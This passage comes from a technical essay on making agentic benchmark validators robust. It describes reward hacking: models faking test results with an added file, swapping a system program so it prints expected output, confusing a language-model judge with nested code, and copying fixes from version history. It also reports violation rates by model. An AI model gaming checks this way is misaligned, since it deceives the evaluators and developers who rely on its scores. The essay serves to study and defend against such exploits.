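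Even Lin and colleagues' evaluator, which accepts any order of steps that respects the dependencies, at first rejected four valid ways of gathering the evidence. All four rejections came from date-handling errors, which they fixed before the main experiment. When they compared its verdicts with human reviewers', it had wrongly accepted 3 of 150 actions and wrongly rejected 2 of 150. A step check can therefore be accurate, but only if its author looks for valid alternatives.

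End-state checks have the same weakness when they allow only one result. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy on a τ²-bench task and failed, even though its solution was better for the customer. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before GPT-5 could book. If it had made the booking, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the expected database contained no new booking.

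Anthropic also accepts some checks on steps. Its sample configuration for a refund agent requires an identity check and limits the refund to $100.

### Forbidding a step without prescribing a path

An evaluator can avoid much of the rigidity by forbidding particular steps instead of prescribing a path. A check that prescribes "approve 100 USDT, then swap on PancakeSwap" fails every other method, but one that forbids approving more than the amount spent passes any method that obeys that rule, including methods the check's author never imagined.

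For the instruction "Sell 100 USDT for BNB", a program can check this prohibition on the transaction log:

1. It collects the receipts of all the run's transactions, in order.
2. It finds each Approval event that the USDT contract emitted for the user's account. The event gives the spender's address and the approved amount.
3. It fails the run if any approved amount exceeds 100 USDT, converted to the token's smallest units.

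The limit comes from the instruction, so nobody has to write a reference script. EVM-QuestBench's runner already collects a receipt for each transaction.

This rule catches the script that approves an unlimited amount and later revokes it, but it has a gap. A script could approve 100 USDT for each of two exchanges, sell through one and then revoke the other approval. Each approval is within the limit, but for a while the two exchanges together could have taken 200 USDT. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this kind of failure in business workflows, where every step passes its own check and the whole sequence still breaks the policy. The remedy here is to keep a running total. If *A*ⱼ(*e*) is the allowance of spender *e* after transaction *j*, the program requires

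$$\sum_e A_j(e) \le 100 \text{ USDT} \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The table compares this rule with an end-state check and with a reference script that approves 100 USDT and sells it in one swap. It assumes all allowances start at zero.

| Script | End state | Steps of the reference script | Limit on total allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 100 and sells 100 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Approves and sells 60, then approves and sells 40 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
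| Approves an unlimited amount, sells 100, revokes the rest | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Approves 100 for two exchanges, sells through one, revokes the other | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Does nothing | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The case in the last row is the reason to combine an end-state check with a prohibition. A run should pass only if the required effects occurred and the log contains no forbidden step.

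Prohibitions can still produce false fails. If the instruction were to buy exactly 0.1 BNB, the script would have to approve slightly more USDT than it spent, so the limit would need a margin. A rule such as "never refund a charge before establishing that it is a duplicate" is harder to write, because the author has to decide which records count as proof. The chain's log doesn't record whether the user agreed to the sale or what the model told them about the price. To check those, the evaluator needs the transcript, and usually a person or a language model to judge it.

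## Passing the validator without doing the task

A rule that only forbids certain steps accepts a script that does nothing, and so do some checks of the end state. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that gave only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

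### Empty success

The empty responses pass because some τ-bench customers ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The model should refuse, so the expected final database is the same as the starting one. A model that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes just like a model that read the rules and refused.

This makes the overall score hard to interpret. Suppose a model passes 60% of the airline tasks. If it passed all of the 38% where nothing should change, it completed only 35% of the tasks that require a change (22 out of every 62). If it failed all of the 38%, it completed 97% of the others. An evaluator should report the two groups separately.

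The easiest safeguard is to run trivial agents before any real model, such as one that returns nothing and one that returns the same transaction for every task. If either passes a task, the task or its validator needs fixing. Zhu and colleagues collected such advice in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. For state checks, evaluators use it to determine whether the expected state covers every result a correct solution could reach, whether the validator also reads parts of the state that should stay the same, and whether a trivial change could produce a pass. In seven of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, a pass did not reliably mean that the model had done the task.

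When the model should refuse a request, the validator should also require evidence that it did the task, for example that it read the ticket's record and told the customer the fare rules forbid the change. Lin and colleagues' benchmark already fails a model that refuses without investigating. Agent-Diff's pass formula would need a similar requirement for such tasks, because if a task had no assertions to fail, a model that did nothing would pass.

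A validator has to check for the effect itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites, and one of its checks looked for a certain command in the database's log. A command can appear in the log without having run, and Zhu and colleagues found that this check overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

### Points without the effect

EVM-QuestBench can give 70 points to a transaction that has no correct effect. If the score is used as a training reward, a model can earn more by not attempting the task. Suppose a model's attempts at a swap either work and score 100 or revert and score 0. A harmless call that always scores 70 then earns a higher average reward if fewer than 70% of those attempts work.

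An evaluator can remove this incentive by multiplying the other points by the result of the balance check, so those points count only if the effect occurred. A loose tolerance creates a similar incentive, since a model can learn to stop just inside it.

### Tampering with what the validator reads

A model can also change the evidence the validator checks. Researchers call this and other ways of exploiting the scoring "reward hacking". *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent searches a benchmark for ways to exploit its scoring. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

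They sort the flaws into eight kinds. The last column gives the number of benchmarks whose main exploit depended on each kind, and four benchmarks each appear in two rows.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The model can change the place where the validator runs | 4 |
| Trusted output | The validator relies on results that the model's code can alter | 4 |
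| Answers within reach | The model can read the reference solution | 2 |
| Running the model's text | The validator executes text that the model wrote | 2 |
| Weak string matching | The right keyword is enough to pass | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An easier achievement earns full marks | 1 |
| Messages to the judge | The output contains instructions for a language-model judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The model has more access than the task needs | 0 |

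The evaluator for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, trusts test output that the model's changes can falsify. It applies those changes and runs the project's tests in the same container. Before running the tests, it restores the original test files but leaves any new files in place, so a model can add one small file that makes the test program report every test as passed.

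A model can also tamper with the tools that the validator uses to read the state. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents set up no display and instead replaced the program that lists the available resolutions with one that prints the three expected lines. The validator relied on that program, so the task appeared to be done.

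A fork has a similar weakness. EVM-QuestBench's scripts receive the node's address, so a script could set the expected balances without making the trade unless the evaluator blocks the node's administrative functions. Single-transaction tasks are partly protected because the runner first records the state after the script returns, so any balance the script has already set is part of the starting state. Workflows are more exposed because their validators check only the final state.

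### Overwhelming a language-model judge

Some results, such as the wording of an email, are hard to check with a fixed rule, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its validator compares each state-changing action with a reference action. It requires exact matches for values such as email IDs and uses the judge for free text.

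The researchers then used the validator as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In search tasks, where the only state-changing action is the answer to the user, the model learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. One message should have named the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The judge accepted it even though it contained long, nested conditions and no name. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the exploit in later training.

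Froger and colleagues also compared the validator's verdicts with human labels on 450 runs. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. But those runs came from models attempting the benchmark, which tests the validator much less severely than training does. If an exploit turns up in one attempt out of 10,000, an evaluation with a few hundred runs will probably miss it. A training run with a million attempts will reward it about 100 times at that rate, and more often as the model learns to repeat it.

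Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common in general. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts and didn't mention them in the prompt. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model mostly by other methods, had a rate of 0.6%. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways, and all 13 models are now old. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing a folder of precomputed answers, lowered the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

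### What models can exploit and what they do exploit

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents type commands into a terminal. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for shortcuts but didn't show them the validators' code. The models found an exploit in 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. A language-model judge separated the exploits from legitimate solutions. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand for 49 of the exploitable tasks and found no mistakes.

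The count of exploitable tasks may be too low. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October follow-up by largely the same team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same three models and the same total of 3,632 successful exploits, but attributes them to 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is now 47 of 89. Both papers count 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, the largest source, so the whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family. It may come from how the researchers merged tasks that appear in several versions.

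Both figures measure what is possible when someone instructs a model to cheat, not how often models cheat unprompted. Luo, Luu and colleagues studied the second question in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026), using 3,810 passing runs from ordinary evaluations on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the run didn't show the ability the task was meant to test. Some unearned passes result only from flaws in the validator, so they count a violation only if the record shows an exploit, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade.

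Language models made these judgements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand and gave the same label to 31. The model judges agreed with them on all 31, but this comparison leaves out the runs that people found hard to classify.

On SWE-Bench Pro, which also consists of changes to real software projects, the violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 on 49 tasks that both had passed. The rate was 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each model had one attempt per task. The violations had a large effect on the scores.

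| Model | Tasks | Passed | Passed with a violation | Passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Each company's newer model scores worse than its predecessor by the validator's verdicts, but far better if passes with violations don't count. The older models' true ability may lie between their two scores, because a model that copied a solution might also have been able to write one.

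Most of the violations involved the project's version history, which still contained the later fix that the model was supposed to write. The runs differed in whether the model could access the history and the internet, so blocked access, rather than a change in the models, may explain part of the recent fall. Little of the fall comes from the newer models passing fewer tasks, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

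On MCP Atlas, where models use tools on real servers, violation rates were only 0% to 4%. A likely reason is that its tasks have no finished solution available to copy. Of the five benchmarks, MCP Atlas is probably the closest to code that acts on external systems.

### Keeping the answers and the validator out of reach

Sampled parameters protect against memorised answers. The random amount in EVM-QuestBench's token transfer can take 9,901 values. Even with a tolerance of 0.1%, the validator would accept a memorised amount only about once in 1,000 tries, and the recipient is also random, so matching both by luck is practically impossible. A model can still memorise a script that works for any amount and recipient, but such a script is a correct solution.

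The evaluator should also keep signing keys outside the model's code, as EVM-QuestBench's runner does.

Zeng and colleagues go further and put the validator in a separate workspace that receives only the expected outputs:

1. They run a reference solution in a disposable workspace and record which files it changes.
2. They use these files to make a list of expected outputs.
3. They create a second workspace that contains the validator, which the model can't access.
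4. After the model's run, they copy only the listed outputs into the second workspace and score them there.

On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, this change alone reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate with attacks based on published exploits from 95% to 18%. But when Opus 5 could read the validator's code, its success rate fell only from 99% to 96%. Separation stops a model from changing the validator but does not strengthen a weak check.

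The list of outputs also has to be short. In one task, the first version copied the whole project folder, so tests that the model had altered replaced the real ones. The fixed version copied only the file that the task asked the model to change.

A blockchain script's expected output is a transaction. An evaluator could let the script read one fork and return a transaction. The evaluator would then sign that transaction and run it on a second fork, whose address the script never receives. Any balances the script altered on the first fork would not affect the score. For a workflow, the evaluator could replay all the transactions in order on the second fork.

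### Testing the validator

An evaluator can test a validator with perturbations before using it. Froger and colleagues start with a reference run and make altered copies with known correct verdicts. Some changes keep the run valid, such as reordering two independent actions, and others break it. The validator should accept the valid copies and reject the rest. For a token swap, a valid change might be a later deadline, and an invalid one might be a different recipient.

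These tests are quick to repeat after every edit, but as Froger and colleagues point out, they catch only the behaviour that someone anticipated. The altered copies may also look nothing like what a model would do, so the researchers added the 450 hand-labelled runs. Neither test is likely to include a message full of meaningless code that confuses the judge, so a validator also needs to be tested against something that actively searches for exploits.

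### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues automate the search and the repairs with three language-model agents. The hacker looks for exploits, the fixer edits the validator, and the solver does the task honestly. The process works like this:

1. The solver tries the original task up to four times, and the researchers drop the task if it never succeeds.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. It can read the validator's code, which partly makes up for using a weaker model than future attackers will have.
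3. If the hacker succeeds, the fixer edits the validator to block the exploit.
4. The solver tries the task against the edited validator. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the program undoes the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.
5. The process returns to step 2 and ends when all three of the hacker's attempts fail or after ten rounds.

Gemini 3 Flash was the hacker and fixer, and the researchers tested the repaired validators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In KernelBench, models write fast programs for graphics processors, and all tasks share one validator. Repairing it cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, repairs cut the rate only from 50% to 39%. This is probably partly because most repairs to a shared validator help every task, while Terminal-Bench tasks need many separate repairs. For attacks without hints about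 known exploits, the success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench.

The solver is meant to prevent new false fails. Without a solver, the fixer could block every exploit by writing a validator that rejects everything, and something close to this happened on KernelBench. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The reference didn't use the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so the fixer could block that function and the reference would still pass. The final validator rejected all the tested exploits, but also all the honest solutions. After the researchers showed the fixer these failures, it relaxed the validator, which then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and still blocked the exploits.

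Even with a language-model solver, the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench fell from 76% to 65%. A single success shows only that one correct method still passes. In a task on repairing a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a comparison with reference values, which also rejected honest solutions that improved the model differently.

In the follow-up, Zeng and colleagues therefore checked every edit in three ways. A reviewer rejects edits that weaken the validator or change the task, the program replays a collection of known correct solutions, and a solver attempts the task from scratch. On the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5's honest pass rate was 93% before the edits and 91% after. Without the three checks it fell to 71%. After fifteen rounds of attack and repair, attackers that could read the validator's code still succeeded 63% of the time, down from 96%.

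Replaying an old exploit is not enough to show that a repair works. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, the recorded exploit failed because the model could no longer get the withheld test from the version history. But another copy of the test was still in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. Wang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked, but when BenchJack searched for exploits again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. These four already had good isolation and fixed scoring rules. After three rounds, BenchJack could find no exploits in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

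Some tasks can't have a reliable end-state validator. In one Terminal-Bench task, the model must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that the data can't be recovered. Inside the test container, the result looks the same as after an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a task needs a different test environment, because changing the validator wouldn't help.

### Leaked and memorised references

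Reference matching avoids many of these attacks because it doesn't run the model's code. A model can't improve its matching score by altering a balance, replacing a system program or interfering with a fork. The scorer still reads the model's output, and it must not execute any of it.

A loose comparison can also be easy to exploit. τ-bench checks the database, but it also checks some answers by looking for the expected text anywhere in the model's reply. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by copying the entire database into its reply. Comparing complete transactions avoids this weakness because extra fields count against the model.

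The greater danger is that if a model has seen the reference, it can copy it and get a perfect score without understanding the task. INTENT2TX is vulnerable to this because its references are transactions on a public blockchain. A model with internet access could look them up, and future models may train on them.

A model can also pass a validator by copying a leaked solution. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark that scores code by running tests. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' version history. The copied fixes passed because they were correct and the tests don't check who wrote the code.

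If a validator calculates the expected result from the task's parameters, the evaluator can draw new parameters for every run. With reference matching, the evaluator also has to generate a new reference each time, for example from a template. This is easy for a simple transfer, but it loses the main advantage of using past transactions, which is that nobody has to write the solutions.

Unpredictable values in a reference can help detect a leak. A model that reproduced the exact deadline of INTENT2TX's 0.0534 ETH swap, which the instruction doesn't mention, would almost certainly have seen the transaction. The models Pan and colleagues tested rarely achieved a hard match without solved examples, so widespread memorisation seems unlikely in those models. A sudden rise in exact matches on such values would be a reason to check for a leak before concluding that the model had improved.
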